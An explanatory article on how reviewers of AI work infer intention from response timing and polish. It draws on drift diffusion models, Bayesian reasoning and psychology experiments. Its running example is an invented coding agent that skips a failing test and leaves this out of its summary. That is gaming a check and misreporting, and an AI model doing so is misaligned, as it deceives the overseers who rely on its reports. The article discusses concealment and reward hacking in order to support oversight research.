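# How overseers infer an AI's intentions from output timing and polish

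## What an overseer sees and what is inferred from it

An overseer is a person or AI model that must decide whether an AI system's output or action is acceptable. Overseers usually see the output, how long it took, how quickly the text appeared, and how polished it looks. From these they often infer things they cannot see, such as how hard the system worked, whether it weighed alternatives, or whether it planned a harmful act. The habit comes from judging other people, whose hesitation and care over details are some evidence of what they are thinking.

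Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs programs on its own, to fix how an online shop calculates refunds. Forty seconds later, the agent returns a 300-line change with consistent naming and a comment on every function. In a short summary, it reports that all tests pass. They pass only because the agent also marked the one failing test to be skipped, which it doesn't mention in the summary.

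The reviewer who finds the skip marker has to decide why the agent switched the test off. The agent may have done it while looking for the fault and accidentally left the test off. It may have taken a shortcut to get the job finished. Or it may have wanted to hide that the refund code still fails. Researchers who train coding agents watch for this kind of edit. The taxonomy in *FrogNano* (2026) counts a skip marker on an existing test as a sign of reward hacking, which means doing well on a check without doing the work the check is meant to measure.

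### What the reviewer can see

Latency is the wait between a request and the response. Engineers usually measure it to the first visible word, as "time to first token". A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft circulated through the internet standards body IETF, divides this wait into network transmission, authentication, admission control, time in a queue and the computation that processes the prompt. Processing the prompt takes most of the time when the server is quiet and the prompt is short, but the queue may take most of it when the server is busy. When a system sends its whole response at once, time to first token equals total time. The reviewer in the invented case receives the response this way, so the 40 seconds cover the queue, the writing and any test runs in between.

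Many current models also write a reasoning trace, or intermediate text, before the answer, which makes "first token" ambiguous. *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that times commercial models, counts the first reasoning token if the model returns one. It also defines a separate measure, time to first answer token, which includes the time spent reasoning. The same model can therefore have both a short latency and a long one, and a user whose screen hides the trace experiences only the long one.

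Pace is the speed at which output appears. The invented change averaged 7.5 lines per second. Artificial Analysis calculates its published speeds by dividing all output tokens, including reasoning, by the duration of the request, and in sessions with several turns it excludes the time tools take to run. A reviewer with only a clock can't count the reasoning tokens or subtract the tool time. To that reviewer, an agent that wrote for five seconds and then waited 35 for the test suite looks the same as one that wrote for all 40.

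Depending on the interface, the "thinking" display shows the full text of the reasoning trace, a summary of it, or only a sign that reasoning is under way. Suppose in this case the reviewer sees a timer that stopped at nine seconds, and no text.

Polish refers to an output's surface qualities, which are its fluency, tidy formatting, length, confident tone and lack of small errors. The 300 lines are very polished.

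The skip marker is the act itself, and anyone who reads that far into the change can see it. It belongs on a separate list from latency, pace, display and polish, which the reviewer considers when asking why the marker is there.

### Effort, deliberation, intention and premeditation

Effort is the work an observer believes went into an output. People also tend to judge quality by it, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. Deliberation is weighing options before acting. Intention is acting to bring about a particular result, and premeditation is forming that intention before acting.

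In human deceit these often occur together, since an elaborate fraud takes work, thought and time. But the complete log of the agent's run, which the reviewer does not have, could show some of them without the others. Here are four logs that would fit the case.

- Several copies of the agent work in parallel for the full 40 seconds and discard a dozen versions of the refund code. One copy switches the test off to isolate a fault, and the marker survives when the agent merges the drafts. A reviewer with this log would put the effort high, but the agent never weighed what to do about the test and had no aim in leaving it off.
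- The agent writes a few sentences for and against switching the test off, and settles on doing so for a single diagnostic run. It then reaches its limit on steps before it can restore the test. There was deliberation, little work, and no intention to hand over a change with the test disabled.
- The test fails, and the agent's very next edit adds the marker so that the run will pass. It considers no alternative and had no earlier plan. This is intention with almost nothing else.
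- Before opening any file the agent writes a to-do list, and the last entry is to skip whatever test still fails. It gives no reasons. Half a minute later it follows the list. This is premeditation without deliberation and with hardly any effort.

Premeditation requires an intention, because it is an intention formed in advance. Otherwise, none of the four requires any of the others, and a tidy change delivered in forty seconds is consistent with every log.

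Criminal law separates the same ideas. California's standard jury instruction on first-degree murder (California Courts, 2022) defines acting willfully as intending to kill, acting deliberately as carefully weighing the considerations for and against, and premeditation as deciding before completing the act that caused death. Under the instruction, the time a person spent considering does not alone settle whether a killing was deliberate and premeditated, since a calculated decision can come quickly: "The test is the extent of the reflection, not the length of time." Jurors share a rough sense of how fast people think, but a code reviewer has no such sense for an agent whose speed depends on the model, the hardware and the number of other users at the time.

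An agent that switches off a test on purpose may be taking a shortcut to finish the job or trying to conceal something from the reviewer. Evidence that it acted intentionally doesn't settle the more serious question of which aim it had.

Everyday language makes this harder. According to Knobe and Burra's *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, people say that someone had an intention based on what they believe about that person's state of mind, but whether they say that the person acted intentionally depends partly on how good or bad they think the act was. A reviewer who is angry about the disabled test might call disabling it intentional for that reason alone, so a researcher who asks about "intentional" behaviour might be measuring disapproval as well as beliefs about the AI's state of mind.

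People dispute whether an AI system can have intentions in the full human sense, but the reviewer only needs to ask whether the marker is in the final change because of its effect. If the test had started to pass, an agent that kept the marker to get a clean run would have removed it, while an agent that lost track of the marker would have left it in. In principle, someone can test for this difference in behaviour by rerunning the agent under changed conditions.

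### Cue use and cue validity

The reviewer reasons from an observed effect back to one of several possible causes, which is called reverse inference. Whether this works depends on two quantities that are easy to confuse. Cue use is how much observers rely on a sign, and cue validity is how well the sign tracks what they want to know.

The distinction comes from the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed from an analogy of Fritz Heider's. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, set it out with a weather forecaster. The forecaster wants to know tomorrow's weather (the criterion, Y<sub>e</sub>), can see only today's temperature and rainfall (the cues, X<sub>i</sub>), and produces a forecast (the judgment, Y<sub>s</sub>). With correlations as the measure:

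- the validity of a cue is the correlation between X<sub>i</sub> and Y<sub>e</sub>;
- the use of a cue is the correlation between X<sub>i</sub> and Y<sub>s</sub>;
- accuracy, written r<sub>a</sub>, is the correlation between Y<sub>s</sub> and Y<sub>e</sub>.

Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinicians in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of a Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median accuracy was 0.47. With the IQ scores, he could also work out how much each clinician relied on each factor and how well each factor predicted IQ. Researchers usually have no such independent measure of the intentions behind a disabled test, so they have to construct cases in which they already know the cause.

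Brunswik's followers also have an equation that breaks accuracy into parts. If the portions of the criterion and of the judgment that the cues leave unexplained are unrelated to each other, it reduces to

r<sub>a</sub> = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub>

where R<sub>e</sub> is how well the cues, optimally weighted, predict the criterion, R<sub>s</sub> is how consistently the judge applies his or her own weighting, and G is how well the two weightings match. Since G and R<sub>s</sub> cannot exceed 1, accuracy cannot exceed R<sub>e</sub>. Suppose latency and polish together correlated at 0.2 with whether an agent meant to hide something (the number is made up). Then a perfectly consistent reviewer with perfect weights would reach 0.2, and more practice with the same cues would not help. The reviewer would need a different kind of evidence, such as the log.

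In the refund case, suppose the reviewer reasons that 40 seconds is too short for thought, so the marker must be a slip. A colleague reasons that such clean work in 40 seconds shows an agent in full command of the task, so the marker cannot be a slip. Both rely heavily on the cues but reach opposite conclusions, and neither has any evidence about whether the cues are valid. Use and validity need separate studies. To measure use, a researcher would show many reviewers the same change with different delays and compare their verdicts. To measure validity, the researcher would collect many changes whose causes are known and check whether the delays differ by cause.

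A cue's validity also depends on what it is used to infer. Latency could be a decent guide to how many tokens an agent wrote without revealing anything about why it wrote them. And cues overlap. A longer output usually takes longer to produce, so a reviewer who is impressed by both the length and the wait may be counting the same fact twice.

Agreement among observers does not show that their inferences are correct either. Chandrashekar's *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports two replications, with 46 and 817 participants, of a 1997 study in which people rated how intentional various behaviours were. The raters agreed closely, whether or not they had received a definition of "intentional". So people do share a concept of intentional action. But reviewers who share both that concept and a mistaken belief about what fast work means will also agree with one another.

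### Why the reviewer needs to know

Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, sorts human failures by cause because the remedies differ. Training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, though better design makes them rarer. Mistakes, where someone does the wrong thing believing it to be right, call for training in good procedures. Violations are deliberate departures from a procedure, usually well-meant attempts to get the job done and rarely sabotage. To prevent them, a manager has to find out why people break the rule. HSE adds that people often misread mistakes caused by poor training as violations.

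The sorting carries over to the refund case reasonably well. If the skipped test was a slip, the reviewer restores it and perhaps adds an automatic check that rejects new skip markers. If it was a shortcut, someone should look at the instructions, since skipping a test is an easy way for an agent to comply when told to make all tests pass. If it was concealment, the team should investigate what else the agent has hidden in earlier changes and decide what access it should keep in the meantime. A team that misjudges the cause will either spend its days investigating slips or repair one test and miss whatever else the agent has hidden.

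Some researchers use rules to limit guesses about an AI's intentions. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches public sources for incidents in which AI systems covertly worked against their users, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent could be pursuing its own aim, or it could have misunderstood or lost track of its instructions. The study's scoring penalises incidents where a mundane explanation is at least as plausible, and its classifier defaults to mundane error when uncertain. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, grades an agent's conduct mainly by the code it writes. Confirmed tampering with the test machinery counts as critical whatever the agent wrote in the transcript, and signs of intent there, such as a remark about just making the test pass, are "supporting only, never primary". Both rules seem sensible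 for auditors with many cases to sort. But a default to mundane error will miss concealment that looks like a mundane error, and *Scheming in the wild* predicts that mundane explanations will become less plausible for some behaviour as models grow more capable.

Overseers would often do better to read the code and the log carefully than to guess from timing, but agents now produce work faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, as the share of changes the company labelled AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%. The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment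 fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%, so the overseer at this company is now more often a model than a person. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, though many kinds of defect do not lead to a reversal.

The company was unusually keen on AI, and other firms have responded differently. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a study of 655 firms by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. After the firms adopted coding agents, the time from submitting a change to its approval rose 56.1%, and comments per change rose 38.6%. Reviewers there fell behind because they read more closely. Neither set of figures shows whether hurried reviewers rely more on speed and polish. That would be unsurprising, since those cues take no effort to read.

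Several kinds of evidence help show how overseers infer intentions from timing and polish, and whether those inferences are accurate. Theory can identify the conditions under which response time carries information about a state of mind. Experiments that vary delay or polish and then ask people for a judgment measure whether people use these cues. In most such experiments with machines, however, researchers ask about perceived effort, thoughtfulness or trust, and the answers don't establish what people infer about intention. Testing whether the cues are valid requires measurements on AI systems themselves, preferably where researchers know what produced the behaviour. Records from trading, hiring, publishing and code review show what people did when something depended on their judgment, but rarely what they would have done without the cue. Trials of altered review screens can show whether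 a warning, an enforced pause or a different display changes what overseers rely on, and whether it improves their decisions.

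## Theory: when response time is evidence of a state of mind

The drift diffusion model is the standard account of why people make some choices between two options faster than others. It relates the time a choice takes to how strongly the person prefers one option. An observer can use the model to infer the preference from the time, but only by knowing or assuming the other factors that affect the time. Decades of experiments help observers estimate those factors for people, but a reviewer looking at a coding agent usually has nothing comparable.

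### The drift diffusion model

Suppose a person is choosing between options A and B. In the model, evidence about which is better arrives moment by moment, and the person keeps a running total, x, that starts at zero. Evidence for A pushes the total up and evidence for B pushes it down. On average it moves at a rate v, the drift, which is large when the person much prefers A and close to zero when the two seem about equally good. Noise of size s makes the total jitter on the way. When it reaches +a the person chooses A, and when it reaches −a the person chooses B. The distance a represents caution, since someone with distant boundaries collects more evidence before acting. In symbols, the change in the total over an instant is

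dx = v dt + s dW

where dW is a random step that averages zero.

Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give the average time the total takes to reach either boundary. In the letters used here it is

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as the number inside it grows. Set a and s to 1. A strong preference, v = 2, gives 0.5 × tanh(2), or about 0.48 seconds. A weak one, v = 0.5, gives 2 × tanh(0.5), or about 0.92 seconds. As v shrinks to nothing the average rises to one second, so people spend longest on the choices where it matters least which option they take. That looks irrational until one remembers that the person doesn't know in advance that the options are equally good, and needs time to find out.

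Noise also produces errors. The chance of ending at the wrong boundary is 1/(1 + e^(2av/s²)), which is 1.8% for the strong preference and 27% for the weak one. On top of the decision time, the measured response time includes seeing the options and pressing the button, which modellers add as a separate "non-decision time".

Economists call the link between strength and speed the chronometric function. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) cite laboratory evidence for it going back to 1931, from both judgments with a right answer and choices based on taste.

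### Working back from a time to a preference

An observer sees the person choose A after t seconds and wants to know whether the preference was strong (v = 2) or weak (v = 0.5). Suppose the two seemed equally likely beforehand, and a and s are still 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the preference was strong divided by its probability if the preference was weak. In this model the ratio is e^(1.5 − 1.875t).

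If the observer learns only that the person chose A, the probability of a strong preference rises from 50% to 57%. Learning the response time as well can change it much more. The probability is 72% if the choice took 0.3 seconds and 21% if it took 1.5 seconds. At 0.8 seconds, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the probability is the original 50%.

Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, carried out this inversion over a continuous range of preferences and tested whether ordinary observers reason similarly. In their first experiment, 415 participants watched videos of someone choosing between two labelled bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds, then used a slider to rate how the person felt about the two items. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strongly prefers the chosen item), ratings fell by 2.87 points for each extra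 second, or about 17 points between the fastest choice and the slowest. Forty participants ignored the time and gave the maximum rating on every trial.

The second experiment asked 478 participants to predict a choice that earlier choices alone could not settle. For example, someone picks A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9, and participants judge whether that person would pick B or C. The slow choice suggests that C is nearly as good as A, so the person should pick C. Participants leaned towards C by 8 points out of 50. When the person had instead picked B over A quickly and C over A slowly, they leaned towards B by 14.5 points, although the model predicts the same lean in both cases. Participants did use the times, but they were surer in comparison trials where the earlier choices settled the answer, leaning by 22 to 25 points.

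Gates and colleagues then asked whether observers allow for caution. A careful person's quick decision probably reflects a strong preference, because weak evidence would rarely reach a distant boundary so soon. A careless person's quick decision is much weaker evidence, so observers should give time more weight when the chooser is careful. The researchers described the chooser as either careful or careless in three experiments, using the bowl videos (481 participants), text-message exchanges (480) and short written scenarios (481). In each experiment, participants inferred a stronger preference from a faster choice and from a more careful chooser. But the extra weight on time for careful choosers was marginal with the videos (p = 0.08), small but significant with the text messages (p = 0.04) and absent in the written scenarios (p = 0.48).

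The materials may partly explain this result. The person in the videos always looked focused, whatever the description said, and in the text-message version only a quarter of participants recognised the careless chooser as careless on at least three trials out of four. But the written scenarios didn't have this problem, and the effect there was closest to zero. People therefore seem to treat speed as a sign of strong preference fairly consistently, and to adjust rather poorly for other reasons someone might be fast.

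All of these experiments measured inferred preference, and all the choosers were human. Gopnarayan, Aru and Gluth (2023), in *From DDMs to DNNs*, list them among several studies, including one by Bavard and colleagues, in which lay people seem to understand that fast choices are easy ones. These studies are not evidence about how people infer intention, because someone may strongly prefer an option without having planned anything.

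### Different causes can produce the same time

The calculation above assumed that the observer knew a. Someone with the strong preference, v = 2, and wider boundaries, a = 1.85, has a mean decision time of 0.925 × tanh(3.7), or about 0.92 seconds. This matches the mean for the person with v = 0.5 and a = 1. An observer who knows only the mean time can't tell a careful person with a strong preference from a less careful person with a weak one.

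Fast choices have the same problem. Modellers can start the running total above or below zero to represent a bias the person had before seeing the options. If the person with the weak preference starts at 0.6, more than halfway to the upper boundary, the average response time falls from 0.92 seconds to 0.49, about what a strong preference produces from a neutral start. Gates and colleagues point out that a very fast choice may therefore not indicate a strong preference, since the head start already explains the speed.

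The starting point is the quantity in the model closest to premeditation, because it is set before the evidence arrives. But a habit of always taking the item on the right would also shift it. So even in the model, a very quick act could come from a plan, a habit or a strong liking formed on the spot.

*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) turned this into an objection to a good deal of published research. Dual-process theories hold that people decide partly by fast intuition and partly by slow deliberation, and many researchers had inferred that a fast choice must be intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues reply that choices are also fast when the options are far apart in value, and that the experimenter decides which options to offer. They imagine two experimenters studying whether people intuitively favour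 ale or bourbon. One happens to stock better ales and finds that people choose ale faster, while the other stocks better bourbons and finds the opposite.

Krajbich and colleagues found the same thing in their own data. In a dictator game, 25 people each made 70 choices between an option that paid them more and an option that paid someone else more. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the sums on offer made the selfish option attractive, and participants chose it 64% of the time. The difference in response time disappeared when the researchers compared choices with equal gaps in value, so it was not evidence that selfishness is intuitive.

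In a second data set, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum later, and neither choice was reliably faster. When Krajbich and colleagues looked only at trials in which the immediate $25 was relatively attractive, choices of the $25 were significantly faster than choices of the larger sum.

Rand, Greene and Nowak had found that faster players in a public-goods game contributed more to a common pot, and had taken this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues also had 175 people play three versions of this kind of game in groups of four. For every unit a player put in, each member of the group received 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units, depending on the version.

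| Return to each member per unit | Contribution by the faster half | Contribution by the slower half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 58% |

The middle difference is not statistically significant, but the other two are, and they point in opposite directions. If a fast choice were always an intuitive one, these people would be intuitively selfish in one version and intuitively generous in another.

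In their reply, *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) concede the main point, that researchers should not call a response intuitive just because it was fast. They add that dual-process theorists already had a name for this mistake, the labelling fallacy. But they defend using response times in experiments that change one feature of a problem. In one such experiment, participants read a description of a man that fitted the stereotype of one group, along with statistics about how common each group was. They took roughly five seconds longer to give the stereotyped answer when the statistics pointed the other way. The delay is decent evidence that they noticed the conflict, because the experimenters had changed little else. Researchers still dispute whether noticing the conflict triggers a separate kind of thinking, and Pennycook and colleagues accept that a drift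 diffusion model can also accommodate the slowdown.

### What economists need before they rely on times

Economists have since become interested in response times, which computerised experiments record with almost no extra effort. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, reviewed 52 studies of decisions in games and found that nearly half used dual-system models. Some of those studies found that selfish choices were faster and others that fair ones were, so they reached opposite conclusions about which behaviour is instinctive. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann favour collecting response times but say they don't solve every problem. Very short and very long times often come from participants who aren't taking the task seriously. Hardware, software and network delays also add error, though this affects comparisons between conditions less than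 absolute times.

Benkert and colleagues list three things besides strength of preference that affect response time. First, people differ in their general speed, and their times are noisy. Second, problems differ in complexity. People choose quickly between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar because the choice is simple, so their speed doesn't show that they care deeply about the dollar. Third, people may use different procedures, answering one question by instinct and working through another. Benkert and colleagues advise expecting a link between speed and strength of preference where strength is the main thing that varies. If people notice how complex a problem is and adjust to it before they start, response time may even rise and then fall as problems get harder.

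Comparing each person only with themselves partly corrects for differences between people. Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016), in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, explain that this requires more than one decision per person. With only one, if errors were faster than correct answers but the people who answered correctly were also quicker thinkers, a researcher could find that errors were slower. They also warn that a response of around half a minute will always include some deliberation, so differences between fast and slow processes are likely to disappear. Most drift diffusion experiments concern choices that take a few seconds, much less time than a 40-second job.

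Repeated choices can distinguish the two people who both averaged 0.92 seconds. The one with the weak preference would pick the less-liked option 27% of the time, and the cautious one less than 0.1% of the time. But choice frequencies alone can't separate caution from preference strength, because they depend only on the product of the two. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that without response times, the drift diffusion model reduces to the logit model, the standard economic model of choice. An analyst therefore needs both choices and response times to recover caution and preference strength separately.

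Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, work out what such data can establish if the analyst assumes little more than that stronger preferences produce faster choices. Suppose someone picks x over y with probability p, which is more than half. It seems to follow that the person prefers x, but a mild leaning towards x on most occasions could mask a few very strong swings towards y. Those swings would make the choices of y unusually fast. The analyst can rule them out if, at every time t,

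share of y choices made by time t ≤ p/(1 − p) × share of x choices made by time t

With p = 0.6 the multiplier is 1.5, so choices of y may be somewhat faster than choices of x, but not much faster. To check this, the analyst needs the whole distribution of times for both options, because a single choice and its time are far from enough.

The signal can be weak even with plenty of data. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) studied people who compare pairs of texts to provide training data for language models, using agreement among annotators as a stand-in for how clear a preference was. Within individual annotators, response time had a median correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. The correlation with agreement shrank to −0.05 when they compared texts of similar length. Response time was therefore almost useless here as a cue to strength of preference,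 and much of its small correlation with agreement came through length.

### Bayes' rule and the refund case

The reviewer in the refund case has one change, one skip marker and a response time of 40 seconds. Suppose that 5% of such markers are attempts at concealment and, for simplicity, that the rest are slips. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The reviewer believes that concealment takes planning, which takes time, and therefore gives a reply this fast a probability of 0.2 if the agent is concealing something and 0.6 if it made a slip.

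Out of 1,000 changes with skip markers, 50 would then be concealment and 950 slips. Ten of the 50 would arrive this fast, and so would 570 of the 950. The probability that a fast one is concealment is

10 / (10 + 570) = 1.7%

The reviewer's suspicion has fallen by about two thirds. The colleague who read the same speed as a sign of command might swap the two probabilities, which would put the suspicion at almost 14%.

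Now suppose that server load and the agent's settings determine the response speed. A fast reply is then equally likely under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the figure stays at 5%.

| Assumption about fast replies | Probability if concealment | Probability if slip | Probability of concealment after a fast reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concealment takes extra time | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
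| Speed shows command of the task | 0.6 | 0.2 | 13.6% |
| Load and settings fix the speed | equal | equal | 5% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The middle two columns differ, and the reviewer and the colleague both filled them in based on how they thought a person would behave.

In practice, load and settings might account for most of the variation in speed but not all of it. Suppose they determine the speed of nine replies in ten, half of which are fast whatever the agent was doing, and the reviewer's original numbers hold for the rest. The probabilities of a fast reply become 0.47 and 0.51, which gives a revised estimate of 4.6%. The reviewer would be right to lower the estimate, but by less than half a percentage point.

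The cue would also have to be very strong to make concealment more likely than a slip. If the prior probability of concealment is 5%, the observed speed would have to be more than 19 times as probable under concealment as under a slip.

### When timing would be informative about a machine

Response time is evidence of what an AI system was doing only if that activity affects how long the system takes. An agent that drafts a misleading summary and revises it has more to write than an agent that simply loses track of a marker, and the extra tokens take time. But an agent that switches off a test on purpose with one edit may take exactly as long as an agent that makes the same edit while looking for a fault, in which case timing cannot distinguish them, however accurately it is measured. Psychologists developed the drift diffusion model's rule that close choices are slow by studying people,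 so a reviewer would need to measure whether it holds for a given AI system before relying on it.

The reviewer also has to hold other causes of delay constant, or measure and subtract them. This requires using the same model and settings, comparing tasks of similar length and difficulty, recording the time spent in the queue and running tools, and making sure nobody has added a delay for effect. Economists sometimes correct for slow respondents by timing them on a baseline question, and a reviewer could similarly send the server a standard request just before and after the job. This would help correct for a busy server, but not for the refund fault being harder than the standard request. Benkert and colleagues likewise warn that a baseline question cannot correct for confusion that only the main question causes.

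A research team could estimate the two probabilities that the reviewer made up by instructing the agent to hide a failing test in some runs, causing it to lose track of a marker in others, and measuring what share of each finishes within 40 seconds. Those shares could replace the guesses in Bayes' rule. They would apply only to that agent on that kind of task, and only to the extent that instructed concealment takes as long as unprompted concealment, which is uncertain. The team would have to measure again after any change of model or settings.

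Repeating a trial is easier with software than with people. A reviewer can often restart an agent a hundred times from the same files and request, and collect the kind of distribution that *Time Will Tell* requires. But those runs would also produce a hundred finished changes, so the reviewer could test purpose more directly, as described earlier, by checking whether the marker stays when the refund test passes.

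## Experiments on how people read the timing of other people

Gates and colleagues showed that people take a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference. Other psychologists have studied how timing affects what people believe about someone's character, honesty and intentions. Most of their experiments keep the act the same and change only how long the person took, or seemed to take, so any difference in observers' judgments comes from the timing. Such experiments measure cue use, meaning how observers use timing to judge someone. Only two of the studies below, both small, also compare observers' inferences with an independent measure of the other person's state of mind. In all the studies, observers judged humans rather than AIs.

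### Quick decisions and moral character

In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) told 119 students and local residents about two men who each find a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decides quickly what to do, while Nate decides only after long, careful thought. Some participants read that both men handed the wallet in, and the others read that both kept the money.

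Participants thought Justin had the worse moral character when both men kept the money and the better one when both returned it. Both gaps were large, at about 1.1 and 1.0 standard deviations of the participants' difference scores (calculated here from the published t statistics). But participants judged the two men side by side, which made the difference in speed easy to notice.

In the second experiment, 553 students each read one version of a story about Pamela, a struggling mother who works for a rich man and is suspicious of his interest in her son. He offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. Depending on the version, she accepts or refuses, after either three seconds or three days. Participants who read that she accepted judged her more harshly if she had taken three seconds, by roughly half a standard deviation. Those who read that she refused thought better of her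 if she had been quick, but this difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The evidence that speed makes a bad act look worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes a good act look better.

Critcher and colleagues think that observers read speed as certainty and certainty as a sign of unmixed motives. They compare a decision to a tug-of-war, which ends quickly when one side is much stronger. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Pamela's certainty at 5.55 when she was quick and 3.43 when she was slow. When she accepted the offer, they rated her desire for the money 3.32 points above her desire to protect her children if she had taken three seconds to decide, but only 1.68 points above it if she had taken three days. In the statistical analysis, perceived certainty accounted for the effect of speed on moral judgment.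 This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers never varied certainty separately from speed.

Participants did not seem to read speed as carelessness. They rated quick Justin as less emotionally impulsive than slow Nate, though this difference did not recur with Pamela.

These experiments measured perceived character and motives. Nobody needed to ask whether Pamela meant to accept the offer, since she plainly did.

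### Delayed answers and sincerity

Speakers usually seem less sincere when they pause before answering a question. Ziano and Wang (2020), in *Slow Lies*, ran 14 experiments with 7,565 participants in the United States, Britain and France. In one experiment, they recorded people saying that they had liked a friend's cake, or denying that they had stolen money from a former employer. They then inserted silence between the question and the answer, leaving the rest of the recording unchanged. The 1,133 participants in the analysis rated the speaker's sincerity from 1 to 7.

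| Silence before the answer | Fall in rated sincerity compared with an immediate answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1 second | 0.10 (not significant) |
| 2 seconds | 0.41 |
| 3 seconds | 0.49 |
| 5 seconds | 0.83 |
| 10 seconds | 0.85 |

The effect was larger in videos of a police interrogation. An actor playing the suspect denied a theft either at once or after about five seconds. The 562 participants rated the denial's sincerity and said whether they thought the suspect was guilty. Sincerity ratings were 1.08 standard deviations lower after the delay. Participants judged the suspect guilty 40% of the time after an immediate denial and 73% of the time after a delayed one.

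Participants thought that slow responders were holding back a truthful thought or making up an answer. In two further experiments, Ziano and Wang changed these beliefs directly, without changing the speed of the reply, and sincerity ratings changed accordingly. This is better evidence that the beliefs affect the ratings than a statistical analysis alone would be.

The effect weakens when observers see less reason to suspect a lie, or have another explanation for the pause. In one experiment, 588 participants imagined asking their best friend about a cake they had baked. A 15-second delay lowered the friend's rated sincerity by 0.81 standard deviations when the friend said the cake was really good, but by only 0.30 when the friend said it was really bad. Participants seem to have taken into account that people rarely need time to make up a criticism.

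In another experiment, researchers asked 800 participants about a man who denied an accusation either immediately or after ten seconds. He was accused of murder or of stealing candy, and the alleged crime had happened that day or ten years earlier.

| Accusation | Effect of the delay on sincerity, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Stealing candy today | 0.97 |
| Stealing candy ten years ago | 0.27 (not significant) |
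| Murder today | 0.64 |
| Murder ten years ago | 0.52 |

An honest person might need a moment to remember whether they stole candy ten years ago, but hardly anyone would need time to remember whether they had committed murder. Participants' ratings followed this reasoning, although the statistical test for the full pattern was barely significant (p = 0.048).

Ziano and Wang also tested whether people can ignore a delay when asked. They showed 567 participants the interrogation videos, then told about half of them not to take the speed of the reply into account. The delay's effect on perceived sincerity was 1.40 standard deviations without the instruction and 0.84 with it. Without the instruction, participants judged slow suspects guilty 75% of the time and quick ones 31%, a gap of 44 percentage points. With it, the figures were 60% and 35%, a gap of 25 points. (The article's text gives 41%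 for quick suspects, but its count of 100 guilty judgments out of 286 makes 35%.) Participants given the instruction still reported giving speed some weight, so some of the remaining effect may have been deliberate.

People are partly right to associate slow answers with lying. Ziano and Wang cite laboratory and field studies in which liars tended to answer more slowly than people telling the truth, probably because a liar has to suppress one answer and construct another. But in Ziano and Wang's own experiments, an innocent suspect who paused because the question was shocking would have looked just as guilty. Those experiments can't show how often the inference is correct, because the speakers gave the same answers at every speed.

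All of the questions were also simple, and people expect a complicated answer to take time. Ziano and Wang cite work by Kupor and colleagues in which observers thought better of a difficult decision if it had taken longer, but worse of an easy one.

### When observers read timing correctly

The main evidence that timing can be a valid cue comes from *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recorded 16 people playing a dictator game, in which the player chose on each trial between two ways of dividing points with another person. Suppose a player's ideal is to keep 60% of the points. The player should hesitate between keeping 50% and keeping 70%, which are equally far from the ideal, but choose quickly between 60% and 90%. An observer who sees several pairs of options and how long each decision took can therefore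 work out roughly what the player wants, even without seeing the choices.

The researchers tested this with 46 observers, who watched 12 decisions by each player and estimated the player's ideal division. The observers always saw the two options. Depending on the condition, they also saw the choices, the timing, both or neither.

| Information shown | Rank correlation between final estimate and true preference |
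| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Timing only | 0.41 |
| Choices only | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.84 |

Timing helped observers when it was the only information they had, but it added nothing measurable once they could see the players' choices. Observers then predicted what each player would do in four new situations. Seeing the choices again improved their accuracy, but seeing the timing had no significant effect.

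Players' decision times contained more information about their preferences than observers extracted. When Bavard and colleagues fitted a drift diffusion model to the times alone, the preferences it recovered correlated at 0.83 with those recovered from the choices alone. In the lens model's terms, the times were a highly valid cue that observers used imperfectly.

But the observers had two advantages that the reviewer in the refund case lacks. They watched the same person make the same kind of decision a dozen times, and they knew the options each time.

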